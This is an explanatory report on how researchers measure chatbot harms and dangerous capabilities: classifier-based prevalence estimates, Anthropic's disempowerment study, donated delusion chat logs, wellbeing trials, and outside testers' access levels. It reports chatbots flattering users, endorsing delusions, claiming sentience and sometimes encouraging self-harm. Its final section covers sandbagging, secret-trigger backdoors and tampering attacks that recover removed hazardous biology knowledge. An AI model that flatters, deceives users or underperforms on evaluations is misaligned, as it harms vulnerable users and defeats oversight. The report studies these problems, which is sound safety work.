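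Outsiders can check an estimate like this only if the developer releases the raw flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. The developer should measure sensitivity and specificity on real traffic, at the threshold it used for the count, and say how many cases it checked. If it publishes a share of users, it also needs to release error rates for users as well as for messages.

Specificity is very expensive to measure directly. To establish a specificity of 99.90% to within 0.01 percentage points, clinicians would have to read about 380,000 messages. It is much cheaper to check a random sample of the flags and find the share that are right, known as the precision. The true share is then

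*p* = *f* × precision / *Se*.

In the example, reading 1,000 flagged messages would narrow the estimate to between about 80 and 120 real cases per million, if the sensitivity were known. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are among the unflagged messages. The imaginary classifier missed ten cases in a million messages, so a clinician who read 10,000 unflagged messages at random would have a 90% chance of finding none of them. Developers can improve the odds of finding missed cases by reading more of the messages that the classifier nearly flagged.

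### Later figures and outside checks

OpenAI has published several updates on mental health since October 2025, but none revises the estimates. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests with simulated conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a second figure produced in the same way, nobody can tell whether the share of users in distress is rising or falling. OpenAI has warned that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

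Outsiders can look for signs of distress in public collections of conversations. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, 0.21% of which counted as mental health use under a conservative definition that required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem. The analysts concluded that the percentage depended almost entirely on how they defined mental health use. Their result can neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's, because most people who seek help are not in crisis, and people whose conversations end up in a public collection may not be typical.

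The measured rate can depend as much on the classifier as on the definition. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built four detectors at Microsoft for risky behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting themselves as better than human friends. All four performed similarly on a test set labelled by a human, with average precision between 76% and 86% and average sensitivity between 71% and 78%. But when the researchers ran them on the same 10,066 chatbot responses from a broad public collection of conversations, the share flagged ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%. The detectors look for chatbot behaviour rather than user distress, but OpenAI's system also has to find something rare in a large amount of ordinary text. When Akpinar and colleagues checked results on outside data by hand, they read only flagged responses, and they say they therefore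 cannot estimate sensitivity or prevalence.

Researchers also work with conversations that people donate. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes involving chatbots. These accounts can't show how common such episodes are, because people choose whether to contribute and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences.

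### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a checkable figure, though for a specialised product. Ash is a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the study's six authors. The researchers wanted to know how often a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and Ash fails to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

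They drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model, acting as a judge, checked each conversation four times for signs of risk. Ash has its own safety classifier, which displays a banner with crisis resources. Psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
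|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources offered | 3 | 0 |

The number of flags fell by more than half between September and December, mainly because the researchers changed the rule for flagging. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three. Someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that Ash's users were in much less distress in December.

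All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The paper divides them by all 800 flagged conversations to get a failure rate of 0.38%. This understates Ash's failure rate, because the psychologists had found no sign of risk in 264 of the 800. Among the 80 cases they confirmed, the failure rate was 3.75%. The rate for all conversations with real risk probably lies between those two figures, since the classifier had caught many of the easier cases.

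None of this would reveal a crisis that the judge had missed. The researchers therefore had clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without telling them what the judge or the classifier had found. Six conversations showed real risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.50% on the share of conversations with an unanswered crisis.

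Because only 1% of the conversations showed any risk, Ash could have ignored nearly half of those and still stayed within this bound. Based on the six real cases alone, the 95% confidence interval for Ash's failure rate when someone is at risk is 0% to 46%. Ash succeeded in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases, so a rate near 46% is unlikely, at least for the kinds of conversation that the judge can recognise.

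Stamatis and colleagues also published the counts from the random sample, which provide the error rates that OpenAI left out. The judge flagged all six real cases and 5 of the other 594 conversations, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 99.2%. With these rates and December's 224 flags, the formula gives an estimate that 1.4% of conversations showed risk. But because the sample had only 600 conversations, the specificity could be anywhere from 98.1% to 99.7%, which would put the estimate between 0.35% and 1.9%.

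Six of the judge's 11 flags on Ash were right. The same judge would be almost useless for finding signs of psychosis in ChatGPT messages, even if it detected them just as well. At 99.2% specificity, it would raise about 8,400 false alarms per million messages while finding 100 real cases, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. It does much better on Ash because people go there to talk about their mental health, so real cases are more common.

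The study could not count every kind of miss. The researchers saw only conversations that users agreed to share, and those users may be more trusting or less distressed than those who refused. They also excluded conversations of fewer than three messages. A very rare type of failure could easily be absent from a sample of 600, and human reviewers can overlook a crisis too. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. The safety classifier missed later messages written only in this code, though Ash's conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered help.

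### Test sets and real traffic

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable responses in 27% of the mental health cases, and the October version did so in 93%. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use, so the 27% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT had been failing nearly three-quarters of users with psychosis or mania.

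To estimate a real-world failure rate from test results, an evaluator would need to weight them by how common each type of conversation is, which test sets don't show. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test set developed with more than 80 mental health experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies, and its developers warn that the mix of topics doesn't match real use. A model that fails in 10% of emergencies and 1% of other conversations would fail in 3.5% of the test conversations, but in only 1.1% of real mental health conversations if one in a hundred were an emergency.

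The same model can also score very differently on different tests. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models four published tests. GPT-5.1 produced harmful responses to 44% of the self-harm prompts in one test, but scored close to 100% on two others. These tests all used the bare model, without ChatGPT's own instructions and filters. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that in tests using long, simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model.

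Hard tests are much better at showing whether one version of a model is safer than another, because both versions can face the same conversation. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce notes that this kind of controlled comparison is impossible with real users, who never have the same conversation twice. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. But many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so none of these percentages is an estimate of how often models do this in ordinary use.

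A test built from old failures can still exaggerate progress, since it leaves out cases that only the new version gets wrong. OpenAI's figures for real traffic suggest this happened. Between August and October 2025, unacceptable responses fell by about 90% on the mental health test, but OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real conversations. For emotional reliance, the figures were 95% on the test and about 80% in real use. For suicide and self-harm, they were much closer, at about 61% on the test and 65% in real use.

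The figures for real traffic measure something more useful, but they give only relative reductions. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so its figures don't show how often ChatGPT still responds badly to someone in crisis.

### Calls for data and the privacy reply

Critics want companies to release more of what they know. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished for "more data transparency from the big model companies". Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its tests contain. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. OpenAI's announcement partly fits that description. Its subtitle is about the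 65% to 80% improvement, but OpenAI also disclosed figures that led to months of unflattering headlines.

The usual objection to sharing these conversations is that they are among the most private people have. Stamatis and colleagues withheld their transcripts for this reason. Akpinar and colleagues argue that even a company's own reviewers may not be justified in routinely reading flagged conversations. They suggest checking a classifier on synthetic and public conversations instead, but concede that its calibration may not carry over to real traffic. This is a serious weakness for a prevalence estimate, because a change of 0.01 percentage points in specificity can double the estimate.

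Privacy justifies withholding transcripts, but not error rates. Sensitivity, specificity and the number of flags contain no information about any individual, and Slingshot's researchers published all of them for Ash. Someone still has to read a sample of real conversations to calculate them. OpenAI could ask users for permission, as Slingshot did, and have clinicians read a few thousand conversations from those who agreed. To check whether these users were typical, it could run its classifier on everyone's conversations and compare the flag rates of those who agreed and those who didn't. Nobody would need to read the conversations of people who refused.

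## Chat logs: whether conversations with AI harm the people in them

AI companies can count the conversations that look harmful, but their logs rarely show whether anyone came to harm, and almost never whether the chatbot caused it. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble, and those who act on its bad advice may never come back to report what happened. Most evidence about actual harm comes from users who have shared their own chat histories and from volunteers in experiments.

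In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm in its chat logs. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, the company's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They did this to find out how often Claude disempowers people, for example by confirming their delusions or making their moral decisions for them.

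### How Clio groups conversations

The researchers relied on Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a tool Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff having to read their chats.

For a conversation in which a woman asks whether her boyfriend's messages are manipulative, Clio first has a language model write a short description of the task, such as "judge a partner's behaviour", without names or other identifying details. Software then turns the description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and a standard algorithm, k-means, uses these to group the descriptions. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's results, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum.

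A language model then reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details. A final check removes any group whose summary still contains them. There can be thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them under broader headings that staff can browse on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it sorted them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries, though they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The test with artificial conversations shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but recognising that a chatbot is misleading someone is much harder.

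### Disempowerment and the potential for it

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are false, if their value judgements are not really their own, or if their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them to put the economy before the environment, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

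To measure disempowerment in this sense, an evaluator needs to know what people value and what they did after the chat. People seldom explain their values in a chat, and Anthropic's privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone from one chat to the next. If a man has Claude write a message ending his relationship, replies "perfect", and opens a new chat a week later to say he regrets it, nothing in the data connects the two conversations.

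Sharma and colleagues therefore narrowed their question to whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user, which they could judge from a single transcript. They did not try to determine whether Claude had actually done so. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and knows far more about the illness. Every doctor therefore has the potential to disempower patients, but many never do. Many of the conversations they count may likewise have done no harm.

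A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make disempowerment worse, including how vulnerable the user seemed and how attached they seemed to the chatbot. If the potential was at least moderate, Opus looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

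| What Opus looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In one group of summarized conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

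These rates depend on how well Opus can judge a conversation, and the main evidence that it judges well is weak. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet this standard for all but the severe ones. With a rate as low as 0.076%, false alarms in one conversation out of 1,300 could account for every case. Opus also had to decide from the chat alone which beliefs were false, and a user who says that her colleagues are plotting against her may be right. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

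They think the figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to say so. They are probably right if Opus rarely reports regret or false beliefs that aren't there. But nobody can tell from the logs whether the true number is slightly higher or ten times higher.

### A rise with too many explanations

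Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the problem was getting worse. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

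The new models may have contributed to the increase, which came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but they probably don't explain all of it. The rate climbed over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared almost immediately. Users had also begun to discuss riskier topics more often, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those topics too.

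More users also seemed vulnerable. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. The share of disempowering conversations could also have risen because users gave less feedback about other things. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are complaints about bad code and 20 are disempowering. If the next model writes better code and the complaints fall to 100, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3%, although the number of such conversations hasn't changed. The researchers could not separate these explanations for the rise.

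Anthropic could have avoided some of this uncertainty by classifying a random sample of all conversations each month and keeping only the counts. That would have given it a trend unaffected by who leaves feedback, without storing anyone's chats for longer. To isolate the effect of a new model, it would also have needed to give the old and new models to similar users at the same time.

The feedback does show that user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where users had acted against their values or judgement, and the low ratings were often because they already regretted what they had done.

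### Chat histories from 19 people

Researchers outside the companies have instead started with people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 such people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and received more histories through the Human Line Project, the support group that also collects accounts of delusional episodes. Journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded histories that weren't in English or showed no evidence of delusions.

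The 19 histories contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A team that included a psychiatrist read samples and drew up a list of 28 behaviours to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked each message against the list, with the three preceding messages for context.

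On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It was less reliable on some of the most serious behaviours. Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They used only the confirmed messages in their analysis.

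The chatbots flattered or agreed with users in more than 70% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Once a user had declared romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to declare it too within the next three messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for a long time may be more likely to become romantic.

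Donated histories show things that Anthropic's study could not. Moore and colleagues could follow one person through hundreds of conversations and see a belief grow from a passing idea into a mission. They could also connect some chats with outside events, because journalists had investigated what happened and the researchers had interviewed many of the participants. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Company-wide data might record that conversation only as a case of severe vulnerability.

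But 19 volunteered histories can't show how common such episodes are without a measure of the total use they came from. The study also had no histories from similarly heavy users who came to no harm. Without this comparison, the figure of more than 70% for flattery and agreement is hard to interpret, because GPT-4o may have treated nearly everyone that way.

### Reports of harm, and a test built from real chats

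The Human Line Project also has an online form that asks people to describe what happened to them or to someone they know. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs.

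These reports contain much more than chat logs do about what happened to people afterwards. More than half mentioned social isolation, a third the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four described a suicide. Only eight (4%) mentioned a recovery, but the share of people who eventually recover may be higher, because each person filled in the form once, sometimes while the episode was still going on, and nobody followed them up.

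The results also depend on who fills in the form. The share of reports mentioning isolation was 54 percentage points higher among relatives and others than among affected people, and the share mentioning loss of insight was 38 points higher. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, but relatives may also be more likely to report the worst cases. The researchers could not verify any diagnosis, and they present the reports as an early warning rather than as evidence of how common the harm is or what caused it.

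In most reports that gave a start date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Most of the 185 reports concern ChatGPT, but potential for disempowerment also increased sharply in the Claude feedback in about June. Something that affected both companies' users, such as wider use or publicity about AI delusions, may therefore explain part of both increases.

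*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) also uses some of the donated histories to test newer models. It contains 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's histories. The researchers give a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and ask it to write the next reply, which another model scores for 16 behaviours. They then discard the reply and return to the original transcript for the next message, so every model is tested on the same conversation.

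GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original chats. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed such behaviour only 50.3% of the time when Moore and colleagues gave it the same excerpts. They had chosen the excerpts because the original replies were bad, and a second attempt at the same reply will usually be less extreme. The original chatbot may also have had instructions or memories of earlier chats that the researchers couldn't reproduce. OpenAI could find out how much each factor contributes by rerunning the chats with the original settings.

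When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversations, the share of replies to suicidal users that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test that uses only short conversations would miss this increase.

DelusionEval can show that the model causes differences between sets of replies, because only the model changes from one set to the next. But no user reads the new replies, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed what the user believed or did.

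### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI began to study how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing after developing a more human-sounding voice for it in 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some early testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the MIT Media Lab, combining chat logs, a survey and an experiment.

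Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature for up to three months. Most rarely triggered the classifiers, but a small group triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group almost completely.

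The survey drew 4,076 responses. The researchers could link answers to chat logs for about 400 respondents who chatted mainly in English. Those who regarded ChatGPT as a friend also had more emotional conversations, which suggests the classifiers were detecting something real. But people chose whether to respond, and OpenAI knew little about their lives. If someone's chats became more emotional over time, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a divorce, was the reason.

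Researchers can deal with this problem by running an experiment that assigns people to conditions at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished the study.

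By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also saw less of other people. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. The holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an app designed to improve students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester among students without the app, and fell further among those who had it. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the app with the whole improvement.

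People who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and less sociable, and this result drew the most attention. But participants chose how long to chat, and those who had less contact with others at the start tended to use it more, so part of the link is probably due to isolation leading to chatbot use. The link was also fairly weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

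The random assignment does support a narrower finding, that the engaging voice probably made people use ChatGPT for longer. People given that voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day, and those given text for 4.35. Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is less reliable because the version affected how long people chatted, so people who spend six minutes a day with a text chatbot may differ from those who spend six minutes with an engaging voice.

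The trial also lost 61% of its recruits. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is reassuring, but people who found the chatbot upsetting may have been among those who left. The trial was also too small to reveal much about delusions or other severe harm. If a month of daily use seriously harmed one person in a thousand, the trial would have included about one such person, and nobody could have told whether the chatbot caused the harm. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

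Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI staff thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The safety researchers' one practical idea from it was to prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The company didn't need to know whether long sessions cause loneliness to decide that such a simple precaution was worth trying.

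### Trials with people who stop using AI

For some time, few studies compared chatbot users with people who don't use chatbots. As late as August 2026, *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) noted that little research had estimated chatbots' effect on mental health, and that the MIT trial had no group that abstained. A trial published in November, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), made the comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for 14 days and 319 to give it up for one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group. If the groups had started out equally lonely, the typical person in the 14-day group would have ended up less lonely than about 54% of the other group.

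That effect is small, and the evidence for it is not strong. The uncorrected *p*-value was 0.028, but the researchers also tested emotional state, and correcting for two tests would have required a value below 0.025. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and those who expected to feel better may have said they did.

An earlier 21-day trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness. The two results are compatible, because a trial of 183 people would probably miss an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, and adding a daily chat is different from giving up every use of AI. Together, the two trials make it unlikely that ordinary use has a large effect on most people's loneliness within a few weeks. Neither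 covers longer periods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the lack of long-term studies among the main gaps in the evidence on mental health.

### What each design can answer

| Design | How common is it? | What does it look like? | Did the chatbot cause it? | What happened to the person afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide logs | Yes for troubling conversations, if the classifier is accurate | In outline, from summaries | No | Only if the user mentions it in the same chat |
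| Donated chat histories | No | Yes, in detail | No | For some people, from interviews and journalists |
| Collected reports of harm | No | As people remember it | No | Up to the day of the report |
| Replayed conversations | No | Yes, for the chatbot's replies | Only for differences between replies | No |
| Survey linked to logs | Among those who respond | In outline | No | Only what the survey asks |
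| Randomised trial | No, if the harm is rare | Yes, if participants share their chats | Yes, for the average effect of whatever was randomised | For a few weeks |

No row has a good answer to the most serious question, which is how often a chatbot causes severe harm to someone who would otherwise have been well. Combining the studies doesn't provide one either, because they cover different people. The volunteers in the MIT trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, while the people who donated their chat histories had exchanged thousands of messages.

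A developer could do better by asking a large random sample of users for permission to link their logs to a short questionnaire every few months. It could then give these users a new model in random order and compare those who had it early with those still waiting. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and agree to it. Requiring consent would make the sample less typical, but the comparison between the two groups would still be fair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe harm from one person in a thousand to two, the study would need about 23,500 people in each group. Few universities could recruit that many, but ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026.

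## Dangerous capabilities: what outside testers can find at each level of access

A tester who gets an AI model to write a workable plan for a biological weapon has shown that the model can help with one, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a test can fail for several reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Testers need the developer's help to rule those reasons out. Experiments on models with public weights suggest that the most valuable help is permission to retrain the model on a few examples, which can bring back abilities that clever prompting misses. Testers with only the public product are in the weakest position, since they often can't tell which model they are testing.

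### Why a failed test is ambiguous

Suppose a model gives useful answers to 1 in 100 questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. It may have learned very little about the subject, or it may have learned a lot but been trained by its developer to refuse. A separate filter may block most of the questions before they reach the model. The tester may have prompted it poorly, perhaps without the tools or reasoning time that a determined criminal would give it. Or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

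Filters, refusals and ignorance combine by multiplication:

share of useful answers = share of questions that pass the filter × share of those the model agrees to answer × share of those it gets right

If 10% of the questions pass the filter, the model answers 20% of those, and half of its answers are right, it scores 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. A model with no safeguards that knew almost nothing would also score 1%, but only the first model would be a capable assistant to anyone who got around its safeguards. Even the 50% accuracy could be misleading, because the questions that passed the filter may have been the milder ones.

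| Why the test failed | How to check | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| A filter stopped the question or the answer | Repeat the test with the filter off | A switch for the filter |
| The model refused | Put the same questions to a version without refusal training | That version, often called "helpful-only" |
| The tester prompted it poorly | Try more prompts and tools, read the model's reasoning, retrain it on a few good answers | Time, the chain of thought, retraining |
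| The model underperformed on purpose | Read its reasoning, retrain it on correct answers, look for signs of deception in its internal activity | The chain of thought, retraining, internal activity |
| The model lacks the ability | Rule out the other four | All of the above |

Poor prompting is hard to rule out because no number of failed prompts proves that the next one would fail. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst answer the model can give is therefore at least as bad as the worst one testers find, and may be worse.

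*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise. A model might recognise that it is being tested and hold back. A developer might cause it accidentally, through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, or deliberately, to get a model through an evaluation. The chain of thought helps testers detect sandbagging if the model writes down its reasons for failing, but not if the developer has trained it to fail without thinking about it.

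### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Evaluators and companies have lacked shared terms for what outsiders receive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. The paper combines the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before.

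| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, chain of thought, versions without refusal training, versions saved during training, filters on or off | Retraining on the tester's own examples, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Internal activity, retraining towards any goal the tester specifies, direct access to the filters |
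| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, dangerous topics included in or left out of the training data, the safeguards and how well they perform, the company's assurances about its own tests | Settings used in the product, a detailed description of the company's test methods | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act |
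| Time | At least 20 working days | No more than AL1 | More than 20 working days |

Retraining usually counts as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class the basic form of it as grey-box access, so it falls under AL2.

With AL1, a tester can ask the model the same questions in four conditions, with refusal training present or absent and the filter on or off. Comparing the scores shows how much each safeguard contributes. A high score from the version without refusals shows that the model has the ability, but a low score shows only that these testers did not find it with these prompts in the time they had. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

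With AL2 access, a tester can measure the model's score, retrain it on some correct answers and measure again. If the score stays low, that is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a run of failed prompts would be. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.

Word probabilities, also part of AL2, let testers measure rare behaviour with far fewer queries. If a model begins to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, a tester who only reads the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities of the opening words can estimate that rate from a single query, as long as the developer reveals the probabilities of unlikely words as well as likely ones. Even a rate this low matters because criminals can automate their attempts too, and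 10,000 tries would give them a 63% chance of at least one answer that begins this way. The answer may still be wrong, however, so someone has to check the rest of it.

AL3 lets testers look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity and compare their own results with the company's full transcripts. Charnock and colleagues expect it to give the most accurate results, but as of January 2026, no outside team had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They did find examples of partial AL2 access, such as letting testers retrain a model or see its word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters to attack.

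Companies have been less generous with time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, well short of the 20 working days in AL1. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong, and they have little time to use any extra documents they receive. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

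Charnock and colleagues do not think that one kind of access can make up for the lack of another. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears, prompting is very unlikely to reveal this, even if the tester has all the training data. None of the three levels provides the comparison needed to answer the original question of whether the model would help someone do harm. A model may give a good explanation of something that library books also explain. To find out how much the model adds, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who have only ordinary sources.

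### What retraining recovers

Che and colleagues tested how much deeper access helps, using Llama 3 8B, a small public model. They applied eight published methods for removing knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon, and saved versions of the model at different stages. Adding one model from other researchers gave them 65 in all. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of "tampering", meaning changes to the model's internal activity or weights. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

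| Method of removing the knowledge | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

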